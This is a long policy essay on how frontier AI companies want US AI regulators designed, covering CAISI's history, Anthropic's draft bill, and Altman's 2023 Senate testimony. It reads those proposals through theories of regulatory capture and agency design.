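# How Frontier AI Companies Want Their Own Regulators to Be Structured

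## The companies, the public bodies and the parts of a regulator

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, several of them have asked American lawmakers for a regulator and specified which department should house it, what it could order a company to do, and whether a judge would have to agree first. These requests are unusual, because firms in most industries resist new regulators or at least do not ask for them.

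In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful models and to withdraw the licence from firms that broke safety standards. By October 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which did not include a licence. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act to halt a dangerous model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that some AI safety advocates reacted angrily and that Anthropic promised to revise the text.

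The companies say they want a regulator because their product is dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Political scientists have a less flattering explanation, that interest groups help design agencies to protect themselves, though the same firm could have both motives.

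### The companies

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models and has released many for anyone to download. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. It is now the AI arm of his rocket company SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI, and Musk has agreed to rename it SpaceXSI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also trains models and has let the government test them.

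### The public bodies

Congress matters most because an agency needs a statute to license or fine private firms. The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, with tiers based on developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They take over in January 2027, but President Donald Trump has opposed most restraints on the industry.

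The Commerce Department, the cabinet department for business and trade, includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. A small office within NIST tests frontier models and has had three names in three years.

It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced on 1 November 2023 (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and to provide places to test them, according to the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The announcement gave it no power to stop a release. The Commerce Department later reported that, in its first year, the institute signed testing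 agreements with leading companies and tested one new model before the model's release.

On 3 June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the testing, still by voluntary agreement, and concentrated on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also took on guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. So the office that examines the companies' models is also supposed to defend the companies abroad, and these jobs can conflict.

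CAISI became CAISSI, its third name, after an executive order in late September 2026 directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 list of functions almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Nearly all the companies' proposals predate the change and so refer to CAISI.

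California is the other place where law on frontier AI is made. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so the state legislature can regulate them directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a lighter one, SB 53, in 2025.

### The parts of a regulator

American courts have traditionally treated an agency as independent if, like the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, it has several members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. Selin (2013), in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, thought this too crude. She coded 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies and found two separate dimensions of independence. One is how far the law limits politicians' choice of an agency's leaders, and the other is how far it limits their review of the agency's decisions. An agency can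 score high on one and low on the other. The AI proposals are easier to analyze if structure is divided further, into eight parts.

**Location** comes first because it determines who gives the orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactors, is outside any department. A bureau inside a department takes direction from the department's secretary as well as from the president and Congress, as Selin points out. CAISI is a bureau within a bureau, and in practice its location has been moving. In October 2026 the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that critics fear this will politicise the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more prominence and money.

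**Appointment and removal** rules determine how quickly a new president can change an agency's course. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, who did not share his aims, and in 1935 the Supreme Court held that he could not do so for political reasons. Selin describes the law as it stood in 2013. In March 2025 Trump directly challenged this protection by dismissing another FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any misconduct. CAISI's leaders have never had such protection. The Commerce Secretary chose the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. In April 2026 the centre hired a director and fired him within days. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned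 in July after three months and that the head of NIST became acting director. The Associated Press calls the centre "independent", which is hard to reconcile with its leaders' lack of protection and these rapid changes of director.

**Jurisdiction** is the set of firms, products and harms that an agency may deal with. Contrary to a common view, agencies do not always seek to expand it. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which for many years denied that it could regulate tobacco and then claimed that it could. The Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim in 2000, and Congress granted the authority in 2009. In AI the dispute is mostly about thresholds. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, the basis for its bill, would cover a developer of very large models only if the firm's annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget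 exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts.

**Powers** run from weak to strong, and familiar agencies illustrate most of the steps:

- Advise: the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can only recommend changes.
- Test: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crashes cars into walls and publishes the results.
- Write rules: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides what listed companies must disclose.
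- Fine: the SEC also seeks financial penalties from firms that mislead investors.
- License: nobody may run a commercial reactor without the NRC's permission.
- Halt: the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

A regulator can keep a product off the market either by refusing it a licence or by ordering a halt. Under licensing, the company must make its case before releasing the product, so a slow or understaffed agency hurts the company. With a power to halt, the product is already in use and the government must make the case against it, so the same agency's delays hurt the public.

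**Funding** affects how much a regulator can do and whom it depends on. The NRC recovers most of its budget in fees from the firms it licenses, though Congress still sets the total. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more. Fees can also be part of a much harsher regime than any company has proposed. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes her October 2026 plan to make AI companies obtain a federal charter, as national banks do. Under the plan, their fees would fund the chartering authority.

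**Source of information** means who produces the evidence the agency uses to make decisions. NHTSA runs its own crash tests, while the FDA relies on clinical trials that drug companies run under its rules. CAISI does its own testing, but on models that companies let it see. In May 2026 it extended its voluntary agreements, which already covered OpenAI and Anthropic, to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that such testing may be rigorous without being independent of industry influence. Private evaluators do not automatically solve this problem, because companies can also limit their access or stop using them.

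**Review by courts** usually happens after an agency has acted. It can push an agency to act as well as restrain it. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that it did. A statute can also require an agency to go to a judge first. The FTC, for example, has to ask a federal court for an injunction when it wants to stop a merger quickly, and Anthropic's draft follows roughly that pattern. The White House budget office also reviews major rules from most agencies before they take effect.

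**Exclusivity** concerns whether anyone else may regulate the same thing. The NRC has sole charge of radiation safety at reactors, and a state cannot set its own standards for it. For AI, other federal agencies might act under older laws. Anthropic says that export controls forced it to suspend access to two models from 12 June to 1 July 2026, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. Among federal bodies, Anthropic's draft would allow only Commerce, acting through the court, to suspend a model. States might also regulate AI. A House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption.

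### How strict the rules are, and who applies them

A company's position on strictness covers which tests it must run, what it must publish and how large a fine it risks. Its position on structure covers who writes those duties, who enforces them and who can change them later. A proposal can combine strict duties with limited government powers, or the reverse. Anthropic's draft would require testing, published safety plans and regular outside evaluation, which is much more than federal law requires now, but it would leave the government only one narrow way to impose a halt. A licensing agency, by contrast, might start by approving everything and then tighten its standards for years without a new vote in Congress.

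A bill can be weaker than another because it asks less of companies or because it gives officials less power over them, and a company might accept one kind of strength while opposing the other. Overall verdicts tend to blur this distinction. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

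Some provisions set a safety standard for companies and also limit the regulator's power. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The duties to test and report would still apply below that threshold, so Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) overstates the limit when it concludes that the government could not regulate such a model.

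### Timeline, May 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for an agency that licenses powerful models | Senate hearing |
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House | Commerce Department |
| 1 November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute | Akin Gump |
| February 2024 | State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California | California Legislature |
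| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Veto message |
| March 2025 | OpenAI proposes voluntary federal partnership together with preemption of state laws | OpenAI's submission to the White House |
| 3 June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI | Commerce Department |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | California Legislature |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | Hatheway |
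| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Hatheway |
| 4 June 2026 | House members release the Great American AI Act draft | Tech Times |
| June 2026 | Anthropic publishes its Advanced AI Framework | Baker Botts |
| 23 July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | Ripon Advance |
| September 2026 | Trump and the heads of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord on internal and external audits | Associated Press |
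| 1 October 2026 | Jayapal releases her charter plan | Broadband Breakfast |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill becomes public | Mother Jones |
| 20 October 2026 | Press reports that Anthropic will revise the draft | Stanciuc |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan outlines a FRONTIER Act that would keep stricter state laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 4 December 2026 | Congress still has no consensus on the core of a bill | Associated Press |

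## How interest groups shape the agencies that govern them

The claim that interest groups help design agencies to protect themselves draws on three lines of research. In 1971 the economist George Stigler explained why an industry might want a regulator. In articles published in 1987 and 1989, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained how lawmakers use procedure to keep an agency loyal to the groups they favour. In 1989 Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, explained why agencies are so often badly designed. Moe's theory is the most useful for sorting the AI proposals because it covers both the groups that win a fight over regulation and those that lose.

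### What an industry gains from regulation

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them. Most people at the time thought either that regulation protected the public or that politics was too irregular to explain.

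He started from the fact that only the state can lawfully coerce people. An industry can profit from that power in four ways:

- Subsidy: airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments through 1968, even if they carried no mail.
- Control of entry: a licence requirement keeps new competitors out.
- Help against substitutes and for complements: butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
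- Price-fixing: a public body can stop firms from undercutting one another.

Stigler thought most industries would rather control entry than receive cash, because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, though half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. He also had evidence that regulators were diligent in restricting entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly which routes, had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60 percent. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew greatly.

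Stigler acknowledged that an informed public would vote such schemes down, but voters can't hold a referendum on every quota, so they leave these decisions to representatives with wide discretion. Industries still don't get everything they want. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got only 3.8 percent. Regulatory procedure is also expensive, and federal reviews added 5 to 6 percent to the price of gas sold across state lines. Outsiders get a say too, including towns that want to keep an unprofitable railway line.

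The weak point of the theory is that industries sometimes lose the regulation they like. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board, although most of the large airlines objected. Still, Stigler's argument explains why a proposal to license AI models arouses suspicion at once, since a licence is a control on entry whatever its purpose. (An agency can also end up protecting established firms without any capture, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has modelled.)

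### Moe's winners and opponents

In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", a chapter in Chubb and Peterson's *Can the Government Govern?*, Moe asked how an interest group would want its agency built. His thesis was that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", according to Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate students' notes with quotations from the chapter.

Moe thought that politicians mostly supply the agency structures that interest groups ask for. A group that gets a law passed still has to rely on officials to carry it out, and those officials know more about their work than the group does. The group doesn't know enough to write good rules for every situation, so it does better to fill the agency with professionals, whose training makes them predictable, and leave them reasonable freedom. If this were the only consideration, agencies would have expert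 staff, broad mandates and plenty of discretion.

An interest group that has shaped an agency may see its opponents win the next election and give the agency different orders, a danger that Moe called political uncertainty. A group that takes this danger seriously will try to put the agency beyond the reach of politicians, including its present friends, through rigid laws and slow procedures, even though these also get in the group's own way. Fear of the next election therefore pushes the group towards "structural designs it would never favor on technical grounds alone".

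The losing side also shapes the agency's design. An American bill has to get through committees, two chambers and the president, so its supporters usually need votes from some opponents, who ask for something in return. Opponents would prefer to have no agency, but if they can't stop it, they ask for features that will keep it from working well. In Moe's view they are "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy".

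Moe listed what each side asks for. The table groups his lists by the part of the agency that each demand affects.

| Part of the agency | Winners who fear losing power want | Opponents who cannot stop the agency want |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate and powers | A detailed law that fixes the agency's mission and the way it decides | Weak powers and structures that hinder effective work |
| Staff and leaders | Career professionals and few political appointees | Appointment rules that let politicians direct the agency |
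| Location and oversight | A safe place in the government and little formal political oversight | Structures that let politicians get at the agency |
| Procedure and courts | Court-like decisions, which protect policy from outside interference | Rights to take part, present evidence, appeal and delay |
| Evidence | (no matching demand) | "Objective" assessments of what each decision will cause |

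Both winners and opponents want judges involved, so a proposal that includes them could come from either side. Winners want court-like hearings because these prevent a new political appointee from reversing the agency's course with a memo. Opponents want appeals because these delay the agency's actions. A judge's role helps the people who wanted regulation if it lets outsiders sue the agency for failing to act, and helps the regulated firms if the agency can't act until a judge agrees.

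A law that lists what an agency must do protects a programme from a later president who would rather do nothing, while a law that lists what the agency may not do protects the regulated firms. Although assessments sound neutral, they take time, and opponents can contest every assumption in them.

Moe applied the theory to three agencies, and the clearest case is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which Congress created in 1970 to protect people at work. Labour unions had won the fight to create it but feared that a later government would let it idle, so they insisted on clauses that require it to act. Business had lost but could still bargain, and it got responsibilities split among several bodies. OSHA writes and enforces the rules, a separate institute does the research, and a separate commission hears employers' appeals. Moe thought that the Consumer Product Safety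 Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were just as much the product of compromise between supporters and opponents.

He also thought that the choices politicians make when they create an agency usually matter more than later ones, although both sides keep fighting over its structure afterwards. That would explain why AI companies spend effort on the details of a regulator that doesn't exist yet. His view may overstate how long structures last. Gersen points out that governments often restructure or abolish agencies, and the US AI Safety Institute kept its original name for less than two years.

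### An invented example

An example with invented numbers helps show why a firm might prefer an agency that serves it less well. Suppose a firm must choose which of two agencies to support. One has wide discretion. Under a friendly president, it approves the firm's products quickly and reassures customers, which is worth 4 to the firm. Under a hostile president, it blocks products with little justification, which is worth −10. The other agency can act only with a court's approval. It requires some paperwork from the firm and does little else, so it is worth −1 under either president.

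If p is the chance of a hostile president, the discretionary agency is worth 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p, to the firm on average. The firm prefers the court-limited agency, which is worth −1, when 4 − 14p is less than −1, or when p is greater than 5/14 (about 36 percent). The limited agency leaves the firm 5 worse off under a friendly president and 9 better off under a hostile one.

The result depends on both the odds and the size of the worst case. If a hostile president could do damage of 20 instead of 10, the firm would switch at 5/24, or about 21 percent. So two firms with the same view of the next election could ask for very different regulators because one has more to lose.

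Now suppose the firm could also choose to have no agency, an option worth 0. It would always prefer this to the limited agency, and it would prefer the discretionary agency to none only if p were below 2/7, about 29 percent. With these numbers, a firm would campaign for the court-limited agency only if it expected some regulator anyway or faced something worse without one, such as fifty different state laws. This changes if the limited agency also benefits the firm directly, for instance by making customers trust the product.

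The calculation includes only the firm's interests. An agency limited by the courts could protect the firm from a vindictive president but do too little for the public under both presidents.

### Stacking the deck

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast proposed in a 1987 article that much of administrative law exists to help "elected politicians retain control of policymaking", according to Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. In their account, legislators can't watch an agency every day, and its officials usually know more than they do and may want different things. Hearings and investigations help, but they are expensive.

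A law might require the agency to announce a proposed rule and invite comments before it acts. This warns affected groups in time to complain to their representatives. Groups that dislike the rule can also sue, so they and the courts do much of the enforcement without Congress having to act. Officials expect these complaints and lawsuits, so they find some policies harder to pursue than others and drift away from the harder ones.

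Legislators can therefore choose procedures that favour certain groups in decisions the legislators will never look at. For example, two laws that define "safe" in the same words can favour different groups, depending on who bears the burden of proof. If a drug company has to show that its drug is safe, patients have the advantage when the evidence is thin. The manufacturer has the advantage if the agency has to show that a product is dangerous, as it usually must with ordinary consumer goods.

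The 1989 article uses the EPA as its case and adds the courts as a third party. A vague law lets judges make policy, according to Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, so legislators also use structure and process to limit judges. Numerical triggers are one such limit. The $1 billion damage threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would bind judges as well as the Commerce Department, though a word like "foreseeable" would leave judges some discretion.

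At least one study found evidence against deck-stacking. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a change Congress made to how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. The agency in charge had to publish its plans and take comments, and under the deck-stacking theory it should have favoured those Congress meant to benefit. Instead, it was more responsive to the doctors who expected to lose money. Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, so the finding is mainly evidence against the idea that a comment procedure makes an agency favour the intended beneficiaries.

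The three accounts differ most over who controls an agency's design and what they fear. In Stigler's, the industry controls it and fears competitors. In McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's, elected politicians control it and fear disobedient officials. In Moe's, the winning groups fear the politicians themselves and have to share the design with people who want the agency to fail. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast would therefore see a strict procedure as a way for politicians to keep control of an agency, while Moe, who criticised their 1987 article in a 1990 essay, would often see it as a way to keep politicians out. In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe later argued that theorists who treat institutions as voluntary exchange give too little weight to power. This criticism is fair for agencies, since the people who lose the argument over a new agency still have to live under it.

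### When a regulated firm is a winner and when it is an opponent

The major airlines that Stigler described were winners because regulation kept their rivals out, while the employers who bargained over OSHA were opponents. An AI company is a winner if it wants an agency in order to displace state laws, reassure customers or hold back competitors, and an opponent if it expects a regulator regardless and wants to keep it weak. A company can be both at once, for example if it wants a federal agency to displace state laws but lobbies Congress to keep that agency weak.

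Firms also seek rules that restrict their competitors. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks, and Stigler argued that the railways, which were losing freight to trucks, had a large influence on these limits. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but at 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (trucks competed less on long hauls) and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the estimated effect of road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The legal scholar Richard Epstein's essay in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later*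 (2022) is subtitled "Interest Group Politics Still Thrives—but Industry Often Comes Second". Among AI companies, a rule against publishing a model's weights would burden Meta, which has many downloadable models, far more than Anthropic.

Telling a winner from an opponent requires evidence from outside the proposal, and timing helps somewhat. A firm that asks for an agency when no bill is in sight probably wants one, while a firm that publishes a proposal after a tougher bill has begun to advance may want to block it. Anthropic's draft became public about three months after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, which looks like the second pattern, but the framework behind the draft came out the month before the Act.

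A firm's behaviour when the threat of regulation recedes helps show whether it wants a regulator. A firm that benefits from an agency keeps lobbying for it even under a president who would be happy to have none, while an opponent loses interest. Opponents also have little reason to ask for a bigger budget for their regulator, so OpenAI's request for more money for CAISI suggests that it wants the centre to work. However, CAISI can't block a model, so strengthening it would put little burden on OpenAI. The best evidence would be which clauses a company trades away first in private negotiations, but the public rarely learns that. Companies' public statements have too many other possible explanations to establish what they want.

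### The farm lobby and the Department of Agriculture

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) is a good historical case because the farm lobby asked, in writing, for a change to the department's organisation chart. Around 1900 the department had ten main bureaus, each dealing with one subject, such as soils, forests or insects. The Bureau of Entomology studied the diseases that insects carry, wrote rules to contain them and gave farmers money to protect their crops. According to American Affairs' *Personnel Is Policy*, this mixture of research, regulation and funding attracted good scientists and made the bureaus hard to capture, because officials had a professional identity beyond helping farmers.

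In 1925, during a farm crisis, President Calvin Coolidge convened a national farm conference. The delegates complained that officials who act as prosecutors create "a feeling of antagonism" and can't then work with the same farmers to advance the industry. They wanted the government to separate service (grants and technical help) from regulation "as completely as possible in organization, personnel, and action". American Affairs reads this as a bid for control, since a bureau that only provides help has less reason to refuse its clients.

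The change took decades. In 1942 Franklin Roosevelt, at his agriculture secretary's request, grouped dozens of Agriculture Department bureaus under marketing, economics, conservation and research. A commission under the former president Herbert Hoover recommended more such grouping in 1949. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower gave his agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, broad power to reorganise the department, and Benson used it to make the new arrangement permanent. By 1960 most of the old subject bureaus had gone. Scholars of farm policy date the lobby's dominance inside the department to around the 1942 reorganisation.

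The farm lobby doesn't fit neatly into either column of Moe's table. It was the department's main beneficiary, yet it wanted more access to the bureaus and showed little interest in insulating them. The 1953 plan provided no insulation. Its fourth section still lets any secretary reassign the department's legal duties to any of its offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA)*, though Congress can restrict this through spending bills. A group that expects every future secretary to be friendly, with a p close to zero in the invented example, would be content with such a structure.

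It is harder to say how much of the reorganisation the lobby caused. According to American Affairs, academic reformers and businessmen wanted it too. The reformers had used the same approach to bring order to chaotic state governments, and the businessmen admired how DuPont and General Motors ran their divisions. One writer explains the reorganisation differently in two posts for the Foundation for American Innovation. The first argues that the lobby backed the reorganisation to make the bureaus obey it, so their decline was intended. The second, *The High Tide of Reform*, concludes that the whole history aimed mostly at tidier organisation charts. Both could be partly true, since the lobby may have wanted control while those with the power to reorganise wanted neat charts. The 1942 order also doesn't closely match the lobby's request, as none of the order's four groups separated regulation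 from everything else.

### Objections

An account that begins with interest groups can miss politicians' own aims. Gersen lists several that a legislator might have when designing an agency, including claiming credit, avoiding blame, staying in office and serving the public. Moe argued that legislators mostly respond to groups anyway, because overseeing a whole agency takes time and wins few votes. They instead value "particularized control", the ability to step in on behalf of a particular constituent.

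Moe thought presidents listened less to special pleading and wanted agencies that take orders, because the public blames a president for the whole government's failures. *Presidents and the Politics of Structure* (Moe and Wilson, 1994) went further and treated the presidency as a powerful institution in its own right. The recent history of CAISI fits this part of the theory better than the part about interest groups. Trump's administration renamed the centre twice and planned to have its senior officials report to the White House, as a president who wanted central control might do without any lobbying. A president can try to add his own layer of control to whatever structure the AI companies ask for.

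A more basic objection is that an agency's structure alone doesn't reveal the motives of the people who asked for it. Gersen distinguishes political uncertainty from policy uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a policy will do. A seat-belt rule, for example, might protect people in crashes but also lead them to drive more aggressively. A legislator who worried about that would ask for an assessment of consequences, which is on Moe's list of opponents' demands. Nobody knows very well how dangerous the next AI model will be, so a sincere supporter of strong regulation could ask for the same thing.

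These theories can also explain too much. If a company asks for a strong agency, Stigler's theory suggests that it wants a barrier to entry. If it asks for an insulated agency, Moe's theory suggests that it has won and fears losing its gains, and if it asks for a weak one, that it opposes the agency. No proposal could then count in the company's favour. The theories are useful only if some proposals would count against them, and some do. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt smaller developers, which a company trying to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to suggest.

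The table of winners and opponents is a more reliable guide to a design's effects than to its author's motives. Altman may have asked for licences in 2023 because he feared what AI could do, but they would still have made things harder for start-ups.

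## A new agency that licenses powerful models

Altman made that request at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

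### What Altman told the senators

In his opening statement Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold, but he didn't mention an agency. Marcus was the first witness to call for one, when he told Durbin that the United States probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, then put the idea to Altman, pointing out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the NRC. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too, and that an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee them. Graham also wanted the agency to be able to take a licence away, which could put a careless company out of business. Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

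John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would impose. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

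Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she couldn't picture a licensing scheme broad enough to cover such a versatile tool. She also pointed out that a rule requiring labels on AI-generated images wouldn't need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed that the models of 2023 didn't require a licensing agency. He wanted one for when AI gets closer to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do.

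Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to define what the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power used to train a model, though it would have to change over time and could fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

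Altman's two examples would lead to very different agencies. In 2023 few models, if any, could have given serious help with a new pathogen. Altman had also told Senator Josh Hawley that the models' ability to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns. A persuasion threshold might have covered the chatbots already on sale, depending on where it was set, though he had just told Hirono that those did not need a licence.

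The choice between a computing power threshold and a capability threshold also affects when a company would need the licence. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it learns what the model can do only afterwards. A capability threshold therefore works for permission to release a model but works badly for permission to build one, unless the agency trusts predictions of the model's capabilities. Altman had asked for licences covering both building and release.

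He wanted a lighter framework for models below the threshold, so that the law would not stop start-ups, individual researchers or the open-source community, which publishes models for others to use and modify. He later told Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that small developers would still have to follow some rules, because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

Altman's answers covered two of the eight parts of a regulator, jurisdiction and powers, and part of a third, the agency's information, through the tests and audits. He didn't say where the agency should sit, who should appoint or remove its leaders, who should fund it or how a company could appeal a refusal. When Hirono asked whether he had in mind something like the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission, he chose neither. These omissions matter because an independent commission and a White House office could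 use the same licensing power very differently.

### The written version

Altman (2023) had made a looser proposal in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, saying that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities, together with incentives for full compliance. Under a registration requirement, a company only has to notify the authorities before going ahead. By writing "or", Altman left room for a regulator that could not keep any model off the market.

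He also suggested that the government organise "multi-stakeholder processes", in which a broad range of experts and organisations would write and update the safety standards. The standards would specify which evaluations a company must run, what it must disclose and how outsiders would check the results. He did not name an agency to run these processes or issue the licences, although he praised NIST's work on a framework for managing AI risk.

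An agency that writes its own tests can set a standard the companies dislike. In a multi-stakeholder process, the companies would take part and probably have a lot of influence, because they know the models best. But the process would also include academic scientists and consumer groups, whom a secretive agency might ignore.

Altman put a new agency first in his answer to an open question from Kennedy, which is a reason not to dismiss his answers as agreement under friendly questioning and treat only the written version as OpenAI's real position. His answer to Graham is weaker evidence, because Graham himself brought up both the agency and the nuclear comparison.

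### The case for existing regulators

Montgomery disagreed with Altman about the agency. IBM favoured what it called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, and companies would have to assess the impact of those uses, including by testing for bias. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency, Montgomery said, "I don't think so", and argued that regulators in each field already had authority. She was less firm about licences and allowed that some tools might need one.

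Her best argument was that Congress could take years to create an agency, and she didn't want to delay action against harms that AI was already causing. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, then pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, some of them created for the purpose, and asked whether she could imagine a specialised agency for AI as well. "Oh, absolutely," she said. By the end of the hearing, IBM was closer to arguing that an agency shouldn't be the only response, or should come later, than to rejecting one outright.

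Hirono raised a more basic problem with regulating by use. The same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator that looks only at uses will act only after the model is widely available. That delay matters little for AI that screens job applicants, because a regulator already oversees hiring, but it matters a lot for AI that could help someone make a pathogen, because bank examiners and hospital inspectors would not be in a position to notice.

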